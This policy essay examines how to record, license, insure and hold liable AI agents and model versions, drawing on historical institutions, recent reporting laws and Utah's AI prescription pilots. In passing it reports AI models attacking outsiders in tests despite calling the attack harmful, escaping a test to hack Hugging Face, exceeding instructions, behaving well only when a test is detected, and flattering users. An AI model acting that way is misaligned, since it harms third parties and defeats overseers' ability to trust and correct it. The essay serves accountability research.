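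These results give reason for caution about judging a model by interviewing it, and they also raise doubts about penalties. Arbel and colleagues expect an AI to respond to a legal penalty once it learns of one, but Mythos 5 did not change course when given facts that led it, in separate runs, to call the attack harmful. A penalty might work better than those facts because it would threaten the task itself. Researchers could test this with replay.

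Replay has limits as evidence. The same model can respond differently to the same input, so repeated runs show how often a version tends to do something, but not exactly why one instance did it in July. The questions and the attacks took place in separate runs, so the results don't establish that any single instance said one thing and did another. The replayed internet was also fake, and Järviniemi and colleagues left out GPT-6 Astra because it suspected this too often for them to trust the results. They believe their main findings about Mythos 5 hold despite these problems.

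Investigators can also replay an incident only if the developer has kept the old weights and lets them use them. AISI had Anthropic's cooperation and could read the models' full reasoning. A small business that loses money to someone else's agent may have only its own records of the interaction.

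## Which ways of recording and judging conduct could carry over to AI

A record of how an AI agent has behaved could warn a business before it loses money to that agent. Merchant coalitions, courts at trade fairs, credit bureaus and criminal registers all gave people such warnings about strangers, but each depended on conditions that AI systems may not meet.

### Coalitions that share warnings

Maghribi merchants had a selfish reason to avoid a known cheat, because he cost more to keep honest. Businesses that use AI have a simpler reason to act on each other's warnings, because if one copy of a model version made unauthorised payments at a bank, another may do the same at a shop. A business that hears about this can protect itself by not letting that version make payments, and nobody has to organise a boycott.

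Getting companies to send warnings is harder. Suppose 11 AI developers each find one dangerous flaw a year that their rivals' models share. Sending a warning costs a developer $5 million in lost customers and saves each of the other ten $2 million. If they all share, each loses $5 million and saves $20 million. But a developer that reads the others' warnings and hides its own flaw saves the $20 million without losing the $5 million. The others can't easily tell that it hid something, because it might have found nothing.

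A developer that warns people about its own model is more like a hospital reporting its own doctor than a Maghribi trader warning friends about a dishonest agent, because the trader was reporting someone else's misconduct. Almost half of US hospitals had never reported one of their doctors.

Warnings about AI can also be dangerous. Unlike a letter about an embezzler, a precise account of how to get past a model's safeguards teaches readers how to do the same. Developers therefore have good reason to share such details only within a small group. They also have to be careful about acting together, since rivals who agree to shut out a supplier may break competition law. It is safer to share the facts and let each company decide what to do.

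The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. In 2025 it announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. They share it privately, so customers can't use it to choose a model.

This kind of sharing should work best against outside attackers. If a criminal group tries the same trick on several companies' models, the first company to notice loses little by telling the others. Sharing is much less likely to discipline the developers themselves. Even if customers shared accurate warnings about a leading model, they might keep using it for lack of a good alternative. The Maghribi network had the same trouble disciplining its biggest merchants.

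### Courts for small transactions

In theory, a fair court could work without force if a trader's good standing was worth more than the judgment against the trader. AI agents can trade very often, which should make good standing valuable. Suppose an agent earns 10 cents from each honest deal, expects 999 more deals on average, and pays 1 percent of its profit to check each partner's record. Its good standing is worth 0.99 × 999 × $0.10, or about $98.90, so it should be willing to pay a judgment of $50. But if its owner can register it again under a new name for 50 cents, the owner will ignore any larger judgment.

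Courts and credit agencies therefore need a reliable way to establish who someone is. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, point out that states had to create ways to do this. As early as the fourth century BCE, the Qin imposed surnames on people in China, which made them easier to tax and conscript. In Athens, a man had to be a registered citizen to enforce a contract in court. Companies today must register with a state before they can sue or be sued in its courts, but AI agents have no comparable system.

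Hadfield and Koh discuss two ways to assign legal liability for what an AI agent does. The law could hold a registered person or company liable for everything the agent does. But courts seldom hold people liable for what they could not foresee or prevent, and someone who tells an agent to "go make $1 million" may not foresee how it will try to do so. The law could also make the agent a legal person with its own assets, which a court could seize. The Algorithmic Corporation is a version of this second option.

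Blycha and colleagues argue that foreseeability is a smaller problem than it looks, because the legal test is whether someone could have foreseen the general kind of harm, not exactly how it would happen. Agents have already exceeded their instructions in published incidents, so an owner can't escape liability just by saying that the agent was unpredictable. If courts agree, every published incident will weaken that excuse.

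Blycha and colleagues propose an independent registry that would link each AI agent to an identified person or company. Software would check the agent's legal authority each time it acted, and the responsible person could withdraw that authority. They say the proposal still needs testing in practice.

New York has enacted a narrower form of registration. Starting in January 2027, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the final text of the state's RAISE Act, requires AI developers with the most powerful models and more than $500 million in annual revenue to file a statement before they operate in the state. The statement must list every name the developer does business under and, if the company is private, everyone who owns at least 5 percent of it. This makes it harder for a developer to escape its record by changing its name, but the law does not register individual agents.

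The court also has to be cheap. If a reviewer earns $30 an hour and spends ten minutes on a complaint, the decision costs $5, which is fifty times the profit on a deal that earns 10 cents. The court could review one complaint in 100, chosen at random, and multiply the penalty by 100. If each fraud gains the cheat 10 cents and every victim complains, a penalty of $10 cancels the gain on average. Reviews would cost an average of only 5 cents per complaint. But this works only if the cheat can pay the $10, so the agent's owner may have to leave a deposit.

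Xu (2026), in *The Agent Economy*, suggests that a program could act as the judge. The buyer's agent would deposit the payment in a blockchain contract, which would release the money once the seller's agent proved that it had done the work. This suits a calculation that a program can verify, but not a legal memo, because somebody still has to decide whether the memo is any good.

Xu would also let agents borrow against their reputation, which would be damaged if they didn't repay. But agents issue their own identities in this scheme, so one could borrow $500, keep it and start again under another name. Lenders could safely lend only as much as a new reputation would cost to build.

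Card companies and online marketplaces already settle many small disputes between people. They can enforce their decisions because they handle the payment and usually know who the seller is. A similar service for AI agents looks practical for small purchases with clear terms, as long as a registered owner has money at stake.

The main danger is that an automated judge may make the same mistake every time. William Martin's forged receipt won him one case at the St Ives fair, but an agent that finds a false proof the judge accepts could use it in a million cases before anyone notices.

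### Credit bureaus for model versions

Lenders share their records to see what other lenders know. Businesses that use AI have a similar but stronger reason to share, because models go out of date so quickly. A business that gives one version of a model 10,000 comparable tasks a day would need 300 days without a failure to be fairly confident that the failure rate was below one in a million, and the developer might have replaced that version by then. A hundred such businesses could reach the same confidence in three days by pooling their results, if failures at different businesses were independent.

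Each business would report the AI system's version, the type of task, and the numbers of attempts and failures. Businesses can often identify failures better than developers can. If an agent orders 500 chairs, the developer may see only that the order went through, while the business knows whether the right chairs arrived.

Some businesses would rather not share what they know. An insurer that has found the best model for handling claims may not want its rivals to know, and a company that admits to failures may be easier to sue. A bureau could reduce these worries by publishing only combined figures. It could also give full access only to businesses that contribute, as credit bureaus do.

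A system for recording AI agents' conduct would need to identify its contributors, since agent registries on blockchains filled with ratings from people who showed no evidence of having used the agent. It should also keep developers from controlling the records. Hadfield and Koh cite a model by the economist Harry Pei in which people can tamper with their own records. In the model, cooperation always breaks down if these people stay for a long time, but it sometimes survives if they stay for a moderate time.

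Developers would need a right to see and dispute what businesses reported, because a business might blame the model for its own confusing instructions or name the wrong version. If the business had kept a good log, the bureau could settle some of these disputes by replaying the task, say 50 times. If the model succeeded every time, its failure rate on that task would probably be below 6 percent, which would suggest that something else had gone wrong.

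The bureau would also have to decide what happens to an agent's bad record when a new version of the agent comes out. Hadfield and Koh ask whether an agent that broke one contract by accident should stay on a blacklist forever. They cite research finding that erasing records can leave an agent's partners better off.

Model updates make it harder to decide which record should apply. Mythos 5.1 attacked outsiders far less often in simulated tests than Mythos 5 had, so judging it by the old record would have been unfair. But if any retraining cleared the record, developers could escape a bad one with a trivial change. A reasonable compromise would be to show the previous version's record, clearly labelled, until the new version had completed enough tasks to have its own.

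Public benchmarks are a starting point, since they already compare model versions on many kinds of task. But they measure performance on set tests, and a model may behave differently in real work. Xu's proposal includes a separate reputation score for each type of task, which would be closer to what a bureau needs.

Pooled records suit AI models better than they suit people, because one copy's conduct is such strong evidence of how the others will behave. The most serious objection is that a successful bureau could steer everyone towards the same version. Hadfield and Koh warn that copies of one agent can make the same mistakes in many companies at once, so the errors don't cancel out. They note that automated trading probably worsened the "Flash Crash" of 2010, which wiped out about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. If 1,000 businesses are spread evenly over ten versions, a fault in one version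 affects 100 of them, but if they have all moved to the top-rated version, a fault in it affects all 1,000.

### Criminal registers and incident reports

French courts, not offenders, wrote the entries in the *casier judiciaire*, and only after a conviction. Most AI misconduct never reaches a court, so registers of AI incidents depend on journalists or on developers' reports about their own models.

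The AI Incident Database, public since 2020, relies largely on news reports, as does a monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Both are useful for learning what kinds of harm AI causes. But they miss incidents that no journalist hears about, and they probably capture a larger share of incidents involving famous companies than of others.

Governments have begun to require reports. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. New York's RAISE Act covers the same group and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2026).

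The EU AI Act has two separate duties to report serious incidents. Article 55 covers the most powerful general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk". *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, quotes the article's requirement to report "relevant information about serious incidents" to the EU's AI Office. *Article 73* covers high-risk systems, such as those that filter job applications or assess people's credit.

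| Duty | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, since January 2026 | Developers, to California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery | No individual reports. A yearly anonymous summary goes to the legislature and governor from 2027 |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Developers, to an office in New York's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | No individual reports. A yearly anonymous summary goes to the governor and legislative leaders from 2028 |
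| EU Article 55, since August 2025 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, to the AI Office | "Without undue delay" | The duty does not include publication |
| EU Article 73, since August 2026 on paper | Providers of high-risk systems, to national authorities | 15 days, or 10 after a death and 2 for some very serious incidents | The article does not require publication |

In both American states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours.

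Article 73 has little practical effect so far. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the amended law, shows that the rules on which systems count as high-risk apply only from December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

The laws also differ in what triggers the reporting deadline. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) explains that California requires a report only once an incident has definitely happened, while New York also requires one if the developer reasonably believes that it has. A developer in California could therefore put off reporting by leaving its investigation unfinished. New York's rule will probably produce more false alarms, but developers can correct their reports later.

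Article 73 requires a provider to tell the authorities before it changes a system in a way that could affect a later investigation, which SB 53 does not require. This rule is useful because it could keep a model available for researchers to replay an incident.

None of these duties expressly requires reporting the number of uses, which is needed to calculate a failure rate. The AI Office could ask for it, since "relevant information" is a broad phrase. California and New York ask for the date of the incident, why it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model, but not for the model version. California already requires large developers to send summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months, and could ask for the number of tasks by version at the same time.

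### How much goes unreported

There are no official figures yet because California's first yearly summary is not due until 2027. The best evidence so far is one large gap in what the state's AI safety law, SB 53, covers. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not apply, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, called this a mistake.

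The law defines a "critical safety incident" narrowly. The definition includes theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model, but only if someone dies or is injured. It also includes harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. Finally, it covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a greater catastrophic risk. A model can break into another company's systems without meeting any of these conditions. The RAISE Act uses the same definition.

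According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California in August to strengthen it. California also cited the hack in its November lawsuit against the company, so a gap in the reporting law did not stop the state from acting on an incident that was already public. The gap matters more for incidents that only the developer knows about. Developers can also miss incidents, as Anthropic did when it first scanned its own records.

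Officials could estimate how many incidents go unreported by using a method that biologists use to count animals. Suppose developers report 40 incidents, members of the public separately report 30, and 12 incidents are on both lists. The public reported 12 of the developers' 40, or 30 percent. If the public's 30 reports also cover 30 percent of all incidents, there were about 100. The two lists together contain 58, so about 42 went unreported. The true number would probably be higher, because a dramatic incident is likely to appear on both lists. SB 53 lets the public send in reports, but it requires the state to review only those from developers.

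These laws currently warn officials but give strangers almost nothing to consult, so a shop owner can't look up whether a model has misbehaved. Even legislators may see only part of a report, because officials may redact what companies call trade secrets (CalMatters, 2025). LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* adds that it is unclear what will happen as a result of companies' reports.

California's legislators kept the reports confidential because publishing them could endanger the public or interfere with the response to an incident. Secrecy also makes developers more willing to report. Suppose news of an incident would cost a developer $50 million in lost business. California can fine it at most $1 million for failing to report, so if reports were public, the developer would do better to hide the incident even if it was certain to be caught and fined. Publishing reports under the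 developer's name would therefore require much larger fines or another way to find out what developers leave out.

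## Which forms of licensing and shared liability could carry over to AI

An electrician's exam assesses one electrician, but a test of a model version covers every copy, because all the copies have the same weights. This makes very thorough testing affordable. If testing a version costs $2 million and people use it for 100 million tasks, the test adds two cents to the cost of each task. No licensing board could spend $2 million on one electrician. Many copies can also be tested at once, so the test can include enough cases to reveal rare faults.

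### How a test result loses its value

A test result applies only to the version tested, and developers keep changing their systems. Mythos 5.1 behaved much better than Mythos 5 in simulated tests, but an update can also make a model worse. Testing every update would be safer but slow. If a developer releases a new version every three months and testing takes two months, customers can use each approved version for only a month before a newer one comes out.

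The deployer can also alter the system without changing its weights. An agent that passed a test when it could only read medical records may behave differently once a hospital lets it order drugs. Ten versions, 50 sets of instructions and 20 sets of tools would make 10,000 combinations, far more than a board could test. A board could instead approve one combination and require a new test whenever any part changed. That would suit a prescription system better than a general assistant.

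Test questions can leak into training data. Suppose a model handles 90 percent of cases correctly and the pass mark is 95 percent. If half the questions have leaked and the model gets all of those right, it scores 95 percent and passes. The leak affects every copy of the model, whereas a medical student who sees the questions in advance becomes one unqualified doctor.

A trial with new patients avoids this problem because nobody has seen their cases before. It can also make it harder for a model to behave well only when it detects signs of a test. If doctors review a random sample of its work afterwards, the model can't predict which cases they will pick. But sampling can miss rare mistakes. If a system averages one serious error per 1,000 prescriptions and doctors check 1,000 out of 10,000, there is about a 37 percent chance they will see none of the ten or so errors.

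### Licensing AI like a doctor

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools as medical devices, mostly for narrow tasks. In *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025) propose licensing general-purpose models instead, much as states license doctors and nurse practitioners. One reason is that several companies may share responsibility for one product, with one building the model, another adapting it and others supplying plug-ins.

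*U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?*, a summary from the University of Pennsylvania's health policy institute (Penn LDI), describes a plan for licensing medical AI. The AI would first pass a national exam, then work under supervision in selected hospitals, like a doctor in training. Its licence would list what it could do, for which patients and how independently. Each hospital could set tighter limits or switch it off.

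The AI system would retake updated tests every year, and a board could put it on probation, demand changes, or suspend or revoke its licence. The board would also publish a list of disciplined models so that patients could look up an AI's record, although they can't look up a doctor in the National Practitioner Data Bank. Yearly tests are too infrequent for software that may change several times a year, so it would be better to require a test after every significant change.

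For riskier tasks, the supervising clinician and the hospital would be liable for mistakes. As the AI worked more independently, liability would shift to the developer. That shift would give developers a reason to keep a human nominally in charge. A doctor who had to approve 300 prescriptions an hour would have 12 seconds for each, too little time to catch many errors, but would still be liable for them.

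Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025), in *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, call the proposal "a clever thought experiment". They doubt that it settles who should be liable, and question whether boards could acquire the necessary AI expertise. According to Penn LDI's *AI Chatbot Boosts HPV Vaccine Intent*, Alon Bergman, Zeke Emanuel and Bob Wachter are more enthusiastic, and think licensing is particularly important for medical AI that plans and acts without supervision.

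### AI prescriptions in Utah

Most state laws assume that whoever prescribes a drug is human, as the law firm Quarles explains in *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals*. Utah has an office that can waive state rules for a company's AI product for one to three years. In January 2026 the state let the company Doctronic use AI to renew existing prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. The AI can't prescribe new drugs, change a treatment or renew controlled substances.

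*Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that doctors would review the AI's decisions for the first 250 patients, then 10 percent of cases in the next phase, and a random sample after that. Even if the first 250 cases went perfectly, the rate of serious errors could be as high as 1.2 percent, or 1,200 in 100,000 renewals.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal for 72 percent of requests, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. When the reviewer asked for more information instead, a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two approved 97 percent of the recommended renewals. In about 22 of every 1,000 requests, then, the AI recommended renewal and neither doctor approved it.

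The doctors who reviewed these cases worked for Doctronic, though the state has begun an independent review. Agreement between a doctor and an AI also doesn't show that patients did well. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* recorded no reports of serious safety incidents, but no robust evidence of benefits yet. Outside testers had found ways someone might deliberately misuse the system.

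When the AI declined to renew a prescription for clinical reasons, doctors thought it was too cautious 31 percent of the time. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That may well help patients, but the results so far would then apply to an older version of the system.

In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the trial's immediate suspension. It had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. The board argued that every renewal requires a clinical decision, and that without one, patients might stay on outdated treatment for months or years. Five months of agreement rates can't rule out that risk. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy replied in *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) that a doctor was still approving every renewal before it went to a pharmacy. The office and the board have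 since set up a joint working group.

The state went further in September, when it let Nolla Health use AI to issue first prescriptions for acne creams. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) explains that a doctor approves each prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the AI prescribes on its own and a doctor reviews its decisions daily. After that, doctors check a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from treatments approved in advance, which makes it much easier to test than a system that can suggest any treatment. This time the company worked with the medical board before launch.

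Utah can't waive federal law, and Sara Gerke, a law professor, asks whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs FDA review. According to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene in the prescription renewals.

### Annual audits in Illinois

Utah's approvals cover one use of AI, while Illinois has chosen to supervise the developer. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes a law signed in July for companies that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train the most powerful models. From 2028, these companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply with the law. They must also publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days.

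The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the engrossed bill that preceded the final law, requires that the auditor have access to all the material reasonably needed for the audit. The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. But the developer still chooses the auditor, who may be lenient in the hope of being hired again.

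The audit also mainly checks whether the developer followed its own plan. A developer could pass by following a weak plan, even though its models might be more dangerous than those of a developer that did not fully follow a strict one.

From January 2027, large developers must also file a statement with the state before they operate there. This resembles a licence, but developers don't have to pass an exam. The engrossed bill sets a penalty of $1,000 for each day without a statement, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1 percent of the revenue of the smallest company covered. Other violations can bring fines of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. The bill does not let officials withdraw a model.

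A licence for a developer can last through many updates, but a patient can learn little from it about a particular system. A licence for a version is more precise but goes out of date at the next release. By licensing a use, regulators can set strict standards for prescribing drugs without restricting a chatbot that suggests recipes. ALEC's *Clinical AI Services Act*, a model bill for state legislators, takes this approach and separates medical AI that a clinician supervises from AI that acts alone.

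A state could combine these approaches by registering each developer, requiring a basic safety test for each powerful version, and reserving the most expensive tests for uses where mistakes are serious and customers can't easily spot them.

### Would licensing protect incumbents?

Milton Friedman opposed medical licensing, arguing that professions use it to keep out competitors. All 11 members of Utah's medical board are doctors or physician assistants, and AI renewals could take some of their work. This is a reason not to let them decide alone, though their safety concerns may still be valid.

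The Cicero Institute's *AI Medical Services Act Model Bill* (2026) would require a supermajority vote for any rule that restricts what medical AI may do. This would make it harder for a board to protect doctors' incomes, but also harder to stop a dangerous system. A better bill would put people who don't compete with the AI on the board and require the board to publish the evidence behind its decisions.

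Licensing could also protect large AI companies from competition by small ones. A $2 million test costs 0.4 percent of annual revenue for a company that brings in $500 million, but 40 percent for a start-up that brings in $5 million. Illinois avoids much of this problem by exempting smaller companies from its audits. Utah's staged trials also help, since a company can start with 100 patients and pay for larger trials as it grows.

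Midwives and doctors were free to work before states began to license them in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, whereas a medical AI generally can't prescribe drugs legally without special permission. Licensing medical AI would therefore let new competitors in.

### Making a developer answer for every copy

Medieval group liability worked when a town could discipline its members and outsiders could tell who belonged to it. An AI developer that runs a model on its own servers meets the first condition better than medieval towns did, because it can retrain the model or shut down every copy, whereas a defaulter banished by Florence might already have fled.

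Showing that a particular copy belongs to a particular developer is harder. Arbel and colleagues imagine an FBI case in which an AI agent gives a Claude build number that nobody recognises. If a label were enough to make Anthropic pay, anyone could shift the blame to Anthropic by using the Claude name. The developer's logs or a digital signature would be better evidence.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, weaken both conditions. The developer can't recall downloaded copies, and users can retrain them to remove safeguards. It is unclear how much someone has to change a model before it becomes theirs. Whoever modifies or runs a copy is better placed to control it, but may be hard to find or have no money. The developer's last chance to prevent harm is before release, so a test of an open-weight model should include copies with the safeguards removed.

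Liability also has to make prevention worthwhile. Suppose a model makes 1,000 mistakes a year that cost customers $5,000 each, and a $2 million safeguard would prevent half of them. A developer that pays for every mistake would avoid $2.5 million in payments by adding the safeguard, which is more than it costs. If only 40 percent of victims claim, the developer would avoid just $1 million and would lose money by adding it. A rule that makes victims prove carelessness would probably reduce successful claims further.

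Some harms could be too large for any company to pay for. Gabriel Weil, a law professor cited by Arbel and colleagues, proposes making developers pay extra damages after smaller accidents that could have been much worse. If one accident in every 1,000 of a certain kind would cause $100 billion of damage, the court could add $100 million to the damages for each of the others. The developer would then have to take the risk of a catastrophe into account before one happened. But courts would have to estimate the chance of something that has never occurred.

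### Insurance and copies that fail together

Insurance can make sure there is money to pay victims, and an insurer that charges more for a riskier model gives customers a reason to avoid that model. But insurers rely on most of their customers not having accidents at the same time.

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses, each with a 1 percent chance of losing $1 million to an AI failure in a year. The average cost is $10 million a year. If the failures are independent, the insurer will owe more than $20 million only about once in 600 years. If all the businesses use the same version and it fails everywhere at once, the average cost is still $10 million, but the insurer has a 1 percent chance each year of owing $1 billion.

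Insurers have responded in different ways. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that let insurers exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian start-up, began offering cover through Lloyd's of London for losses when an AI system performs worse than expected. The system has to be tested before this kind of policy starts, so an insurer could end up doing some of a licensing board's work. The insurer would also have a reason to limit how many of its customers relied on the same version of a system.

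### The cost of withdrawing a model

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic had launched Fable 5, a version of Mythos 5 with added safeguards, three days earlier. The Next Web (2026) reports that the company couldn't reliably tell foreign users from Americans, so it shut off both models for every customer. This appears to be the first time the US government has forced a commercial AI product offline.

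According to Q Radio's *Anthropic withdraws access to powerful AI model after US government order*, the government gave no specific details of its concerns, and Anthropic believed officials had misunderstood a "narrow" way around Fable 5's safeguards. The Star's *US order cutting access to Anthropic's AI models sparks criticism* (2026) adds that the company called the software flaws exposed by this workaround "minor". Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but outsiders couldn't judge who was right without the government's evidence.

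The shutdown also affected people who were using the models for cyber defence. American Banker's *Anthropic shuts down Mythos 5, Fable 5 due to government order* reports that JPMorganChase was one of the companies testing Mythos to find weaknesses in their own systems. In The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026), the AI policy researcher Helen Toner called export controls "very poorly suited" to the government's aims, because allies were supposed to be using the models to strengthen their cyber defences.

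Officials had few better tools. An executive order earlier that month had relied on voluntary reviews before release and gave them no way to stop a release. The ban on foreign users was no longer in its original form by July, since the UK AI Security Institute was testing Mythos 5 that month.

Developers sometimes withdraw models themselves. In April 2025 OpenAI reversed an update to GPT-4o within days because the updated model flattered users too much. That August it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5, then restored the older model for paying customers after many complained. The April update was easy to reverse because the previous version was still available and few people had come to depend on the new one.

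Withdrawing a widely used model may cost more than the harm it prevents. Suppose a version is worth $10 million a day to its users, and a fault in how it handles payments costs them $1 million a day. Shutting it down would cost users more than it saves them. If the developer expects the regulator to reason this way, the threat of a shutdown won't deter the developer. But if payments account for only $100,000 of the daily benefit, banning the model from making payments prevents the same harm at a hundredth of the cost.

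Regulators have restricted an AI system without withdrawing it everywhere. In January 2026 Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines temporarily blocked Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, after people used it to make sexualised images of real people. Users in most other countries kept their access, and xAI responded by restricting image editing. Bressman and colleagues propose probation and limited licences, which would give a medical board similar choices.

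Regulators could also require developers to keep an older version ready. If the older version gives users 95 percent of the benefit of the new one, they lose only 5 percent when the new one is withdrawn. This won't help if both versions have the same fault, so the older one needs testing too.
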